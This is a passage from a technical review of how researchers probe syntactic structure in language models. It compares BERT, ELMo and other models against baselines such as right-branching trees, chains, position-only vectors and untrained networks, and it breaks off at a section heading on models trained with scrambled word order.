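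BERT's overall lead over the baseline is small, but the gap varies widely by type of phrase. BERT's trees contained 45 percent of noun phrases, compared with 25 percent for the baseline, but only 47 percent of verb phrases, compared with 72 percent, and 52 percent of subordinate clauses, compared with 69 percent. BERT's trees therefore differ substantially from the baseline's, with more of the phrases in the middle of the sentence and fewer of those that run to its end.

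Wu and colleagues acknowledged that reviewers found the scores underwhelming. They replied that nothing in the method pushes its trees towards linguists' annotation, and that the scores are a lower bound on what BERT captures.

### How much the parser contributes

Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Branching Bias of Syntax Extracted from Pre-trained Language Models*, devised a test for whether a parsing method favors left- or right-branching trees. They reversed the word order of every sentence in an English corpus and treebank, which turns a right-branching language into a left-branching one, and trained separate models on the original and reversed versions. A method that favors neither direction should score about the same on both.

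| Method | English | Reversed English |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed masking, BERT | 35.8 | 19.5 |
| Perturbed masking's parser, random scores | 26.1 | 15.4 |
| Gap-based decoder, BERT | 24.9 | 25.2 |
| Gap-based decoder, random scores | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| Right-branching tree | 35.8 | 10.4 |

Without any information from BERT, the perturbed masking parser scored about eight points above random trees on English. Li and colleagues used the released code and do not report whether they switched off its optional bias, so the result may not apply to the unbiased version. Their scores are lower than those of Wu and colleagues partly because they trained their models on much less text. They also computed F1 over the pooled phrases of all sentences instead of averaging it over sentences, and their right-branching baseline is also lower than usual.

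They found that bias can enter before decoding. In left-to-right models such as GPT-2, the first word can attend only to itself and the second to itself and the first, so their attention weights differ greatly even when they are random. Later neighbours differ less, so the largest gaps come early and the resulting trees branch to the right. With random attention of this kind, the otherwise unbiased decoder scored 20.4 on English and 13.2 on reversed English. Trained GPT-2 models did not simply follow this pattern. With Kim and colleagues' method, they scored 31.1 on English and 36.3 on reversed English.

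Niu, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Using Roark-Hollingshead Distance to Probe BERT's Syntactic Competence*, called the right-branching baseline "overly simplistic" and described BERT's lead over it as slight. They found that perturbed masking's trees matched right-branching trees with an F1 of 56.1, compared with 42.1 against the treebank. The treebank's trees match right-branching trees with an F1 of only 39.8, so the method makes English look more right-branching than it is.

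Given random vectors, the parser scored 29.7 on the full test set and 51.6 on sentences of up to ten words, compared with 58.0 for BERT on those short sentences. It therefore needs little information to do fairly well on short sentences. Given distances computed from the correct trees, it scored only 50.1 on the full set, so it makes poor use of good information on longer sentences. BERT's score of 42.1 may therefore understate what its vectors contain, although the right-branching tree scores 39.8 without any vectors.

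Niu and colleagues also checked the idea behind the method. If impact reflects phrase structure, two neighbouring words should affect each other less when the smallest phrase containing both is higher in the tree. They therefore expected a strong negative correlation between impact and this height, but on the full test set the average correlation was weakly positive, between 0.20 and 0.26.

The dependency trees from perturbed masking raise a different problem. *What does Parameter-free Probing Really Uncover?* (Buder-Gröndahl, 2024) reproduced these trees and compared them with UD word by word. The head differed from UD's for 58 percent of the words. In about a third of these cases, the perturbed-masking tree attached the word to the root of the sentence, usually the main verb. For example, in "I don't know why I chose her", it attached "why" to "know" instead of "chose". The head differed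 for 24 percent of subjects of the root, but for 81 percent of subjects of relative clauses.

Wu and colleagues had concluded from their narrow lead over the chain baseline that BERT mostly captured simple, local dependencies. Buder-Gröndahl found that the links averaged 3.66 positions, slightly longer than UD's 3.52. Most of the examples examined also put the head to the left, while the chain puts it to the right. Neither a preference for short links nor imitation of the chain explains the errors. Telling the algorithm the correct root may have made attachments to it more common.

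Some of the disagreements are matters of convention. The method often makes a preposition the head of its noun, as SUD does and UD does not. But it also attaches the subject of an embedded clause to the main verb, which no standard theory of grammar does. Buder-Gröndahl doubts that human grammar is the right model for describing BERT's internal organisation. A possible narrower explanation is that impact on a hidden word mixes syntax with meaning, and the main verb helps to predict many words that do not depend on it.

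### A larger lead without the bias

Li and Lu (2023), in *Contextual Distortion Reveals Constituency*, obtained a clearer result by scoring whole spans of words. They borrowed three tests that linguists use to identify phrases. A phrase can usually be replaced by a single word, stand alone as an answer, or move to another place in the sentence. Li and Lu applied these tests to each span by replacing it with one mask symbol, masking everything around it, and moving it to the front and the end. They measured how much the vectors changed, expecting smaller changes for real phrases.

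Longer spans tend to show smaller changes whether or not they are phrases, so Li and Lu rescaled the scores within each length. They then searched all binary trees for the one with the lowest total score. This search has no built-in preference for left- or right-branching trees. The table compares BERT-base's results on the PTB test set and includes percent recall for three types of phrase.

| Source of the tree | F1 | Noun phrases | Verb phrases | Prepositional phrases |
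|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-branching | 9.0 | 11 | 1 | 5 |
| Kim and colleagues, no bias | 32.4 | 42 | 28 | 31 |
| Right-branching | 39.8 | 25 | 72 | 42 |
| Wu and colleagues | 42.1 | 45 | 47 | 51 |
| Kim and colleagues, with bias | 42.3 | 46 | 49 | 43 |
| Li and Lu | 49.0 | 65 | 39 | 74 |

A lead of nine points is much harder to attribute to the parser than a lead of two. The nine-point lead comes from noun and prepositional phrases, while recall for verb phrases remains far below the baseline's. Li and Lu used annotated trees only to choose the layer.

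They also tested multilingual BERT on eight other languages, where it averaged 45.8 and scored 43.7 on Korean. They compared these scores with those of other unsupervised parsers but not with the branching baselines. Left-branching trees scored 27.2 on the Korean data in the speech study, which suggests that multilingual BERT does much better than that baseline on Korean, though the two treebanks differ.

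Evidence of this kind from left-branching languages is valuable because the field has concentrated on English. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformer language models and found that they focus too heavily on English and on BERT. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of methods for explaining language models, presents perturbed masking as a technique that avoids a key pitfall of trained probes. However, avoiding trained probes does not remove a parser's bias.

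Another way to control for branching direction is to compare matched sentences. Kennedy (2025), in *Evidence of Hierarchically-Complex Syntactic Structure Within BERT's Word Representations*, applied Hewitt and Manning's structural probe to sentences with the same dependency structure but different constituency trees. When such sentences also have the same length, a right-branching baseline gives them the same tree, so it cannot explain a difference in the distances the probe predicts.

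## Word vectors without context, and position alone

The chain and the right-branching tree use only word order. A probe can also use word identity, since even a vector computed without context can encode both a word and its position in the sentence. These two kinds of information help the probe in different ways.

### Word identity alone

ELMo computes its input vectors from each word's spelling, before its recurrent layers add context, so these vectors are static and contain no information about position. With Hewitt and Manning's probe, they scored 26.8 UUAS on PTB, compared with 48.9 for the chain and 77.0 for ELMo's next layer.

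Repeated words account for some of the shortfall. In "the dog near the trees barks", both tokens of "the" have the same vector h. The predicted distance between them is

‖B(h − h)‖² = 0

whatever the matrix B contains. If all the other distances are above zero, the minimum spanning tree has to include this link, and no treebank would. At least one of the five links is therefore wrong, so UUAS cannot exceed 80.

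The probe also cannot match the articles to their nouns, because the two articles are equally far from "dog" and equally far from "trees". Suppose it correctly links "near" to "trees" and "dog" to "barks", and has learned that articles go with nouns. If the algorithm breaks ties by taking the earlier word, it attaches both nouns to the first "the", and UUAS drops to 60.

A word that occurs k times forces k − 1 links between its own tokens. One example sentence in Hewitt and Manning's appendix has 24 words, including three tokens of "the", two of "assets" and two of "sold". These repeats force four of the tree's 23 links. At least three of the four are wrong, so UUAS can be at most 87.

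A limit of 87 is still far above 26.8, so most of the shortfall must have another cause. With static vectors, the probe predicts the same distance for a pair of words in every sentence, whether they are neighbours or twenty positions apart. For "the" and "dog", the best it can do is predict a tree distance between those typical of sentences where the article belongs to "dog" and sentences where it belongs to another noun. In a sentence with five nouns, it cannot identify which one an article belongs to. It can still learn that prepositions tend to link to nouns, or that "interest" and "rates" usually belong together. This probably explains why it does better than random trees, which scored 9 in Hoover and colleagues' tests.

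Changing the geometry does not help context-free vectors, which are identical for every occurrence of a word and so put repeated words at distance zero in any space. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces*, measured distances in a curved space whose volume grows exponentially with its radius, much as the number of words in a full tree grows with its depth. This raised BERT-base from 79.8 to 83.7 UUAS, but ELMo's input vectors scored 25.8, slightly lower than before.

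### Why the distances suffer less than the links

ELMo's input vectors do better on DSpr. than on UUAS, though they still score below the chain (0.44 against 0.58). UUAS depends on getting the shortest distances right, while even a roughly correct ranking of all the distances raises DSpr. Word identity helps with that ranking because verbs tend to be near the top of a tree and articles near the bottom.

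Using ELMo's input vectors, Hewitt and Manning's depth probe found the main word in 54.3 percent of sentences, and its predicted depths had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the true ones. The chain rarely finds the main word, and its depth correlation is 0.27. Word identity is therefore a better guide to depth than word order, even though it is much worse for finding links.

Depth and distance are related by

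d(i, j) = depth(i) + depth(j) − 2 · depth(a)

where a is the highest word on the path between i and j. If the path runs through the main verb, depth(a) is zero and the distance is just the sum of the two depths. "Near" has depth 3 and "barks" has depth 0, so they are 3 apart. Words high in the tree thus tend to be close to all the others.

A probe could use this with static vectors by giving each word its own direction, nearly perpendicular to the rest, and a squared length equal to the word's typical depth. The squared distance between two different words would then be about the sum of their depths. This sum should rank distances fairly well in long sentences, where many paths run through or close to the main verb. But it would identify links poorly, because every word would be closest to the main verb. In the example, the spanning tree would join the two articles and attach everything else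 to "barks", giving a UUAS of 20.

### Position alone

Now suppose that the vectors contain only positions. Let the vector for position i have 1 in its first i entries and 0 in the rest. For a six-word sentence, two of the vectors are:

- position 2 ("dog"): (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0)
- position 6 ("barks"): (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1)

The vectors for positions i and j differ by 1 in exactly |i − j| entries, so their squared distance equals their linear distance. For example, positions four apart have a squared distance of 4. This applies Coenen and colleagues' construction for trees to a chain. A probe that leaves these vectors unchanged recovers the chain exactly.

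The position vectors in real models do not have this form, but a linear probe can convert them if they are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. In that case, there is a matrix B that turns each one into the corresponding vector of ones and zeros.

Training would not produce exactly this matrix. Words twenty positions apart are rarely twenty links apart in the tree, so the training objective favours a B that shrinks long distances. Shrinking them need not change either score, since both depend only on the order of the distances by size. Chen and colleagues' hyperbolic probe, with its position-only baseline, had the same DSpr. as the chain (0.58) and a slightly lower UUAS (45.7).

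### Where models keep word order

BERT and GPT-2 learn a vector for each position and add it to the word's vector at the input. Their layer 0, the vectors that enter the first attention layer, is therefore a baseline that includes both word identity and position. BERT also adds a vector that marks which of two input texts a word belongs to. That vector is the same for every word in a single sentence, so it has almost no effect on the differences between word vectors that the probe measures.

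Many later models supply position inside the attention mechanism instead. Of the models that Vigneaux and colleagues probed, DeBERTa uses relative encodings, which give the attention mechanism the distance between two words. ModernBERT and GPT-J use rotary encodings, which rotate the vectors that attention compares. The angle of rotation depends on each word's position, so the result of the comparison depends on the distance between the words. The rotated vectors are used only to compute the attention weights and never enter what Vigneaux and colleagues call the residual stream, the running vector for each word that every layer reads and adds to.

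At layer 0 of GPT-J, both tokens of "the" therefore have the same vector, and the argument about repeated words applies again. Layer 0 is a much weaker baseline for GPT-J than for BERT. If both models gained 30 points over their own layer 0, some of GPT-J's gain would come from added information about word positions.

*Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) trained structural probes on Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, using 3,000 PTB trees, to test whether adding a syntactic component made trees easier to recover. Its plot of UUAS by layer leaves out the embedding layer. For the study's main purpose, comparing versions of the same model, the original model is the natural baseline. The Llama and Qwen models also use rotary encodings, so including the embedding layer would have shown only what word identity contributes, without position.

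### Word and position together

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell built a baseline that does not depend on how the tested model handles position. They took a 300-dimensional fastText vector for each word and appended BERT-base's 768-dimensional vector for its position. The combined vector, which they call Fast+Pos, has 1,068 dimensions, close to the 1,024 of the large models they tested. They tuned the baseline's probe with the same search over training settings as the models' probes, so that poor tuning would not put it at a disadvantage.

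For these vectors, the probe's matrix splits into a block U that acts on the word vector w and a block V that acts on the position vector p. The predicted distance is

‖U(w_i − w_j) + V(p_i − p_j)‖²

If U and V map into perpendicular directions, this equals

‖U(w_i − w_j)‖² + ‖V(p_i − p_j)‖²

which is a word part plus a position part. By setting U to zero, the probe can recover the chain from position alone. With BERT's layer 0 this is harder, because the model has already added the two vectors together and the same matrix has to act on both. The probe can separate them only so far as word and position vectors point in different directions.

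The sentence "the big dog saw the cat" illustrates what the combination can do. Suppose the probe has learned a word part of 1 between a noun and any other kind of word, 2 between two different kinds of word that are not nouns, and 0 between words of the same kind. Let each step along the sentence add 0.6. The distances from the first "the" are then:

| Other word | Word part | Position part | Total |
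|---|---|---|---|
| big | 2 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| dog | 1 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| saw | 2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| the (second) | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| cat | 1 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

The word part alone would link the article to the other article, and position alone would link it to "big". The total is smallest for "dog", the correct word. In effect, this probe has learned that an article attaches to a nearby noun, without any information about the rest of the sentence.

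For the whole sentence, the spanning tree recovers four of the five links, a UUAS of 80, while the chain recovers three. The spanning tree's one mistake is linking "cat" to "dog" instead of "saw", because two nouns have a word part of 0. A better choice of U might avoid this error, but no choice would make the probe's output depend on whether "saw" already has an object.

The probe can also learn word order. If U and V do not map into perpendicular directions, expanding the square leaves a third term,

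2 · U(w_i − w_j) · V(p_i − p_j)

whose sign changes when the two words swap places. The probe can use this term to make an article closer to a noun that follows it than to one that precedes it.

Rules like these cover a good part of the treebank. By Vigneaux and colleagues' counts, determiners make up about 10 percent of the links in the PTB test set, and nine out of ten are within three positions of their noun. Adjectives, auxiliary verbs, numbers and nouns that modify other nouns are usually even closer to their heads. Together with determiners, they make up a third of all links. The chain already recovers many of these links, but it misses the article in "the big dog" and in every other phrase where something separates an article from its noun.

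### What the combination scores

Hewitt and Manning's third baseline combines word identity with order by replacing each word's ELMo input vector with a weighted average of the input vectors of all the words in the sentence. The weight halves with each step away from the word. In the example, the vector for the first "the" now includes a good deal of "dog" and the vector for the second a good deal of "trees", so the two are no longer identical. Neighbouring words also get similar vectors, so the probe can estimate roughly how far apart words are.

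This blend scored 51.7 UUAS and 0.61 DSpr., just above the chain on both. ELMo's first recurrent layer leads the plain input vectors by 50.2 UUAS points, and the blend's fixed formula, which was not learned from text, closes about half of that gap. The blend's depth scores were the same as those of the plain input vectors, and both found the main word in 54.3 percent of sentences.

Chi and colleagues later left context-free vectors out of their multilingual study because Hewitt and Manning had found them weak. That is a fair description of ELMo's input vectors, which contain no position information, but Chi and colleagues' own results suggest that it need not hold for BERT's, which do contain it. One of their baselines kept multilingual BERT's trained word and position vectors and randomised the attention layers above them. It scored 57.4 UUAS in English, 16 points above the chain. The random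 layers mix in some context, so the score doesn't measure word and position alone, but the input vectors were the only trained part of the network.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell trained probes on Fast+Pos and on layer 0 of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. They considered these baselines' high scores reason enough to be cautious about claims that such models know syntax. BERT was still clearly better than Fast+Pos at recovering links, scoring 20.4 UUAS points higher even on sentences with nonsense words, which remove most clues from meaning.

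They also argue that none of these baselines encodes any syntax, because the vectors contain no context. That depends on what counts as syntax. The rule about articles and nouns works only if the vectors distinguish the two, and fastText and BERT learned that distinction from raw text. A lead over Fast+Pos therefore measures what context adds and excludes what the model learned about parts of speech. A lead over the chain includes that knowledge, along with everything else that word identity lets the probe guess.

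Layer 0 can do almost as well as the contextual layers when the task depends on such knowledge. *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Difference in Multilingual BERT* (2022) tested whether languages that differ more in syntax also differ more in how multilingual BERT represents their grammatical relations. The correlation was 0.80 at layer 7 and 0.72 at layer 0. BERT's layer 0 includes positions, so some of the 0.72 may reflect simple differences in word order, such as whether verbs come before or after their objects.

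## Networks that were never trained

Hewitt and Manning represented each word as a mix of ELMo's input vectors, in which a word at distance d has weight 1/2^d. This mix scored 51.7 UUAS, almost twice the score of the unmixed vectors, although the formula was not fitted to any text. Networks with random weights mix word vectors in a similar way, and a probe can recover even more of the tree from some of them.

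### How mixing records word order

Suppose that all the words in a long sentence are different, and that their vectors have length 1 and stand at right angles to one another. Every pair of words then has a squared distance of 2, so the vectors contain no trace of word order. Now add to each word's vector half of each neighbour's vector, a quarter of each vector two positions away, and so on. Away from the ends of the sentence, two blended vectors m positions apart have a squared distance of

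2 · [5/3 − (m + 5/3)/2^m]

This is 0.67 for neighbours, 1.5 for words two positions apart and 2.17 for words three apart, and it approaches 3.33 for distant words. Turning the sums into averages shrinks all these distances by the same factor. Neighbours are now closest, so the minimum spanning tree is the chain, even if the probe leaves the vectors unchanged. Each blend also contains more of its own word than of any other, so the probe can still learn which kinds of word tend to be linked.

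Hewitt and Manning's fourth baseline replaces the formula with a random BiLSTM, a recurrent layer of the same size as ELMo's own. An LSTM reads a sentence one word at a time and updates a running state:

c_t = f_t · c_(t−1) + i_t · g_t

Here c_t is the state after word t, g_t is new content from that word, and f_t and i_t are gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at every step. If the random weights are small and there are no bias terms, the gates stay close to 1/2, so each word's content roughly halves at every later step, much as in the fixed formula.

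The random layer preserves more information about word order than the formula does. A BiLSTM concatenates the outputs of two LSTMs, one reading left to right and the other right to left. The vector for "dog" therefore represents the words before it separately from the words after it, while the formula adds them together. Each LSTM also multiplies its previous output by a random matrix at every step, so a word affects the output differently after one step than after three.

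| Vectors | UUAS | DSpr. | Main word found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo's input vectors | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |
| Decaying average | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 |
| Random BiLSTM | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
| ELMo's first trained layer | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |

The random layer closes two thirds of the gap in UUAS between ELMo's input vectors and its first trained layer, and three quarters of the gap in DSpr. It closes less than a third of the gap in finding the main word, which may depend more on the whole sentence than on a word's neighbours.

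Hewitt and Manning inspected the trees from the random BiLSTM and found mostly simple departures from the chain. An example would be linking an article to its noun across an adjective. The baseline's 11-point lead over the chain therefore need not involve long or nested dependencies.

### Earlier results with untrained encoders

Untrained networks had already done well in tests of whole-sentence vectors. In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) compressed each sentence into one vector and trained classifiers to predict the sentence's properties from it. One task was to sort sentences into eight classes by the depth of their constituency trees, using sentences chosen so that length would not reveal depth.

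| Source of the sentence vector | Tree depth, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Most common class | 17.9 |
| Average of fastText vectors | 37.1 |
| BiLSTM trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another | 41.6 |
| BiLSTM trained to predict the next sentence | 44.6 |
| Untrained BiLSTM | 46.2 |
| BiLSTM trained to translate into German | 52.3 |

Two of the trained networks did worse than the untrained one. The untrained networks' scores also depended on their design. The BiLSTMs in the table form the sentence vector by taking the highest value in each dimension across all words. An untrained BiLSTM that used only its final state scored 28.5, and an untrained convolutional network scored 30.3, both below the score for a plain average of word vectors.

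Conneau and colleagues suggested that multiplying word vectors by a random recurrent matrix gives "a form of positional encoding", but doubted that this was the whole explanation. The untrained BiLSTM was also 73.3 percent accurate at detecting sentences in which they had replaced a random noun or verb, about as accurate as most of the trained versions. Position doesn't indicate which sentences have such a replacement, and the researchers found no clear reason for many of the network's errors.

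*No Training Required* (2019) reports that random encoders rivalled trained ones mainly on tasks that depend on picking out certain words, such as identifying the tense of a sentence.

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained classifiers to predict each word's part of speech and supertag from its vector. A supertag is a detailed label for how a word combines with others. The supertag for a transitive verb, for instance, records that it takes an object on its right and a subject on its left. Their data has 1,327 supertags, and a sentence's supertags leave few possible parses.

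| Source of the prediction | Part of speech (%) | Supertag (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent label for each word | 89.9 | 71.6 |
| Untrained BiLSTM | 93.8 | 85.4 |
| Left-to-right language model | 95.4 | 84.9 |
| Bidirectional language model | 97.0 | 93.1 |

The untrained network beat the left-to-right language model on supertags, even though the language model was trained on 63 million sentences. A supertag often depends on words further to the right, which a left-to-right model has not yet processed. An untrained control is therefore fair only if it has access to the same context as the trained model.

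Zhang and Bowman suspected that the classifiers were working out the neighbouring words from the random vectors, then memorising which label went with each combination of words. To test this, they trained classifiers to take a word's vector and name the word a few positions away. The untrained networks did better at this than every trained network, so the trained networks' advantage on supertags cannot come from storing more information about neighbouring words. Memorising combinations takes many examples, and when the classifiers were trained on only 1 percent of the labelled data, the untrained networks fell below the baseline that gives each word its most frequent label.

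### Inside a random transformer

A transformer has no running state, and its random layers affect the vectors differently. In a model like BERT, the steps are roughly these:

1. The model adds a position vector to each word's vector.
2. For every pair of words, an attention layer multiplies the two vectors by two different matrices and takes the dot product of the results as a score. If the matrices contain small random numbers, all the scores are close to zero.
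3. The layer converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If the scores in a six-word sentence lie between −0.1 and 0.1, every weight lies between 0.14 and 0.20, close to an equal share of 0.17.
4. For each word, the layer uses these weights to average the vectors of all the words, after multiplying them by another random matrix. Since the weights are nearly equal, every word gets nearly the same average, a.
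5. The layer adds this average to the word's existing vector, h, in the residual stream.
6. A small feed-forward network then transforms each word's vector separately, and the layer adds the result to the stream as well.

The structural probe works with the difference between two words' vectors. After step 5, this is

(h_i + a) − (h_j + a) = h_i − h_j

so the shared average cancels out. The feed-forward step and the rescaling that follows each addition change the vectors, but they act on each word separately and bring in no further context. A probe on a random transformer should therefore score about the same as a probe on its input vectors.

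Results from program code fit this account well. *AST-Probe* (Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues, 2022) trained a probe to recover abstract syntax trees, which record how the parts of a program nest inside one another. It tested both CodeBERT, a transformer trained on code, and a version that kept CodeBERT's word vectors but had random layers above them.

| Vectors | Python F1 | JavaScript F1 | Go F1 |
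|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT's input vectors | 35.7 | 36.6 | 45.9 |
| Random layers added | 37.1 | 36.4 | 46.9 |
| Trained CodeBERT | 75.1 | 71.9 | 81.3 |

The random layers changed the score by less than two points in each language, while the trained layers roughly doubled it in Python and JavaScript. RoBERTa, which was trained on English text and not on code, reached 68.4 on Python. Much of the trained models' lead therefore does not require training on code.

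A random BiLSTM helped ELMo much more than random layers helped BERT, because BERT's input vectors already contain position information and ELMo's don't. Random layers can also make BERT's results worse, since larger random weights make attention less even, which adds a different arbitrary blend of vectors to each word.

Models such as GPT-2 and Llama also have a causal mask, which lets each word attend only to itself and earlier words. The average therefore differs from word to word and no longer cancels out.

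Averaging over the current and earlier tokens can reveal position even in a model without position vectors. If the text begins with a special start marker and attention is equal, the marker makes up 1/2 of the average at the first word, 1/3 at the second and 1/7 at the sixth. Because this share falls with each word, a probe that isolated it would place the words in order along a line, and the minimum spanning tree would join each word to the next.

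The strength of an untrained baseline should therefore depend on the model's design. GPT-J's layer 0 contains no position information, but its causal mask would supply some after a single random layer, so an untrained copy should be a stronger baseline than layer 0. ModernBERT also lacks position vectors but has no causal mask, so its random layers should contain much less information about word order.

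### Multilingual BERT with random layers

Chi and colleagues ran the largest comparison of this kind, using multilingual BERT and UD treebanks in eleven languages. Their baseline network was only partly untrained, since it had random attention weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones but kept its trained word and position vectors. It scored about the same at every layer, as the account above predicts, and they reported results from layer 7.

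| Language | Chain UUAS | Random layers UUAS | Trained UUAS | Chain DSpr. | Random layers DSpr. | Trained DSpr. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 57.1 | 49.8 | 72.8 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Chinese | 44.2 | 41.1 | 66.3 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Czech | 45.4 | 57.3 | 83.7 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| English | 41.5 | 57.4 | 80.1 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Farsi | 52.6 | 43.2 | 70.7 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
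| Finnish | 50.1 | 54.9 | 76.3 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| French | 46.4 | 61.2 | 81.3 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| German | 42.8 | 55.2 | 83.4 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Indonesian | 55.2 | 53.2 | 74.4 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Latvian | 47.0 | 53.0 | 77.1 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Spanish | 44.6 | 55.3 | 79.4 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Average | 47.9 | 52.9 | 76.8 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |

The trained model beat the random one by between 20 and 28 UUAS points in every language. Its lead over the chain varied much more, from 16 points in Arabic to 41 in German. Chi and colleagues measured an average lead of 22 UUAS points and 0.175 DSpr over the stronger baseline in each language.

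They also trained probes on ten of the languages and tested them on the eleventh. With the trained model, these probes averaged 70.4 UUAS, 17 points more than probes on the random network, even though the random network's probes had trained on trees from the test language. The trained model's lead therefore doesn't depend on fitting the probe to annotated sentences in the test language.

Chi and colleagues plotted the difference between the probe-transformed vectors of each word and its head, for English and French. With the trained model, word-head pairs with the same grammatical relation formed clusters that mostly included both languages. With the random network, many clusters contained a single word, such as English "for" or French "pour", and pairs with the same relation in the two languages overlapped little. This suggests that the random network's vectors reflected which words were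 present but did not group them by grammatical function across languages.

### Fewer correct links, better distances

The random network scored lower than the chain on UUAS in Arabic, Farsi, Indonesian and Chinese, but higher on DSpr. in all eleven languages. The two metrics can differ in this way because DSpr. uses the distances between all pairs of words, not just the pairs linked in the parse tree.

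UUAS and DSpr. can diverge, as the example sentence "the dog near the trees barks" shows. A probe could estimate the distance between two words by adding their typical depths, say 0 for the verb, 1.5 for nouns, 2.5 for articles and 3 for prepositions. This probe attaches all the other words to "barks", so its UUAS is 20, compared with 40 for the chain. But its DSpr. is about 0.28, compared with 0.12 for the chain.

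The structural probe's training objective counts the error on every pair of words, and in a 20-word sentence only 19 of the 190 pairs are links. A probe with access to word positions could reproduce the chain of adjacent words, but it will give up some correct links if that improves enough of the other distances. Chi and colleagues warned that UUAS alone is not enough to evaluate the probe, since a perfect score requires only that linked words be close and all other pairs be far apart.

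Arabic, Indonesian and Farsi have the three highest chain scores, so the trade-off hurts most there. This doesn't explain Chinese, which has a below-average chain score. The trained model also has its lowest UUAS in Chinese, so the cause may be something that makes Chinese trees harder to recover from either network, such as the treebank or the way the model splits Chinese text.

### What "untrained" leaves in place

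Most of these networks still contain word vectors learned from text. Conneau et al., Hewitt and Manning, Chi et al., and Hernández López et al. all put random layers on top of trained word vectors, as does the "Random BERT" baseline in *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022). Zhang and Bowman randomised the word vectors as well as the layers.

*Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues, 2023) tests both kinds of control on multilingual BERT. Its probe recovers directed trees, so the table gives UAS, the percentage of words assigned the right head.

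| Network | Arabic | English | French | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything random | 38.9 | 37.8 | 39.8 | 39.6 | 36.1 |
| Random layers, trained input vectors | 31.0 | 41.9 | 40.6 | 46.4 | 42.0 |
| Trained input vectors only | 43.3 | 45.6 | 48.2 | 49.7 | 46.6 |
| Trained model | 63.1 | 74.2 | 76.0 | 84.4 | 75.4 |

According to the paper's tables, keeping the trained input vectors helped in every language except Arabic, though its text states the reverse. Adding random layers to the trained input vectors lowered the score in all five languages, by 3 points in German and 12 in Arabic, so random attention can make the position information harder for a probe to use.

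The trained input vectors helped more when the probe predicted each word's relation to its head, such as subject or object. They raised accuracy over the fully random network by 5 to 13 points, and adding random layers changed accuracy by less than 1.5 points. The word itself often indicates the relation, since an article is nearly always a determiner, but it does not identify the head.

A trained model's lead over a network with random layers but trained word vectors measures what the model learned about combining words in context. Its lead over a fully random network also includes what it learned about individual words.

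Even with a fully random network, a probe can find the right head for nearly 40 percent of words. Each word has the same random vector wherever it occurs, so the probe can learn from the treebank that one vector belongs to an article and another to a preposition. Zhang and Bowman found that random word vectors were as good as trained ones for predicting parts of speech when all the labelled data was used.

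In a space of 768 dimensions, a linear probe can assign arbitrary outputs to at most 768 linearly independent vectors, which is enough for the most common words but not for a whole vocabulary. With trained vectors, a rare noun lies near more common nouns, so what the probe learns about the common nouns can carry over to the rare one. This probably explains much of the gain from keeping the trained vectors.

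Random networks do far worse without a trained probe. For example, Wu and colleagues' perturbed masking method scored 10.2 UAS on a random BERT. The fully random network in the table scores much higher because its probe learned from annotated trees.

### Fully random networks on artificial grammars

Artificial languages remove some of the clues that real words provide. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) wrote grammars that generate strings hundreds of symbols long. In the hardest, there are only three symbols, and the same short sequence can belong to many different phrases. They trained networks with GPT-2's architecture on these strings, then trained a probe to identify which of three categories of phrase contained each symbol at each of five levels of the tree.

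| Level of the tree | Random network (%) | Trained network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest phrases | 71.3 | 100 |
| Second level up | 49.9 | 97.6 |
| Third level up | 44.6 | 94.3 |
| Fourth level up | 59.1 | 88.4 |
| Largest phrases | 68.6 | 85.9 |

Guessing evenly among the three categories would be right a third of the time. The random network does best on the smallest and largest phrases. The smallest contain only two or three symbols, so nearby symbols reveal a lot about them. The largest cover long stretches of the string, so a symbol's position alone probably gives a good idea of which phrase it belongs to. Training helps most in the middle levels, where neither clue is enough. The random network's scores also depend on this probe, which can itself combine vectors from different positions.

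Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, returned to natural language with a probe that has the same form as one of BERT's attention heads. They measured how many bits of information about a sentence's dependency tree the probe could extract from the vectors. They subtracted what the same kind of probe could predict from positions alone, so that merely preserving word order would not raise a network's score.

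Pimentel and colleagues estimated that an English sentence contains 31.2 bits of information about its tree on average. Their probe extracted 28.0 of these bits from trained BERT, 27.7 from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa, which are both related to BERT. It could not extract most of this information from an untrained network with BERT's architecture, and they concluded that the tree structure in the trained models' vectors came from training.

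## Models trained on scrambled text

An untrained network has not learned which words are nouns, which words tend to occur together, or how English uses word order to mark a subject. A trained model's lead over it could come from learning any of these.

A more precise control is the same architecture trained on text with scrambled word order. This model can still learn that "dog" and "barks" often appear in the same sentence, but it is unlikely to learn that the subject usually comes first. Researchers then probe it on ordinary sentences, as they would a normal model.

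### Scrambling the training text

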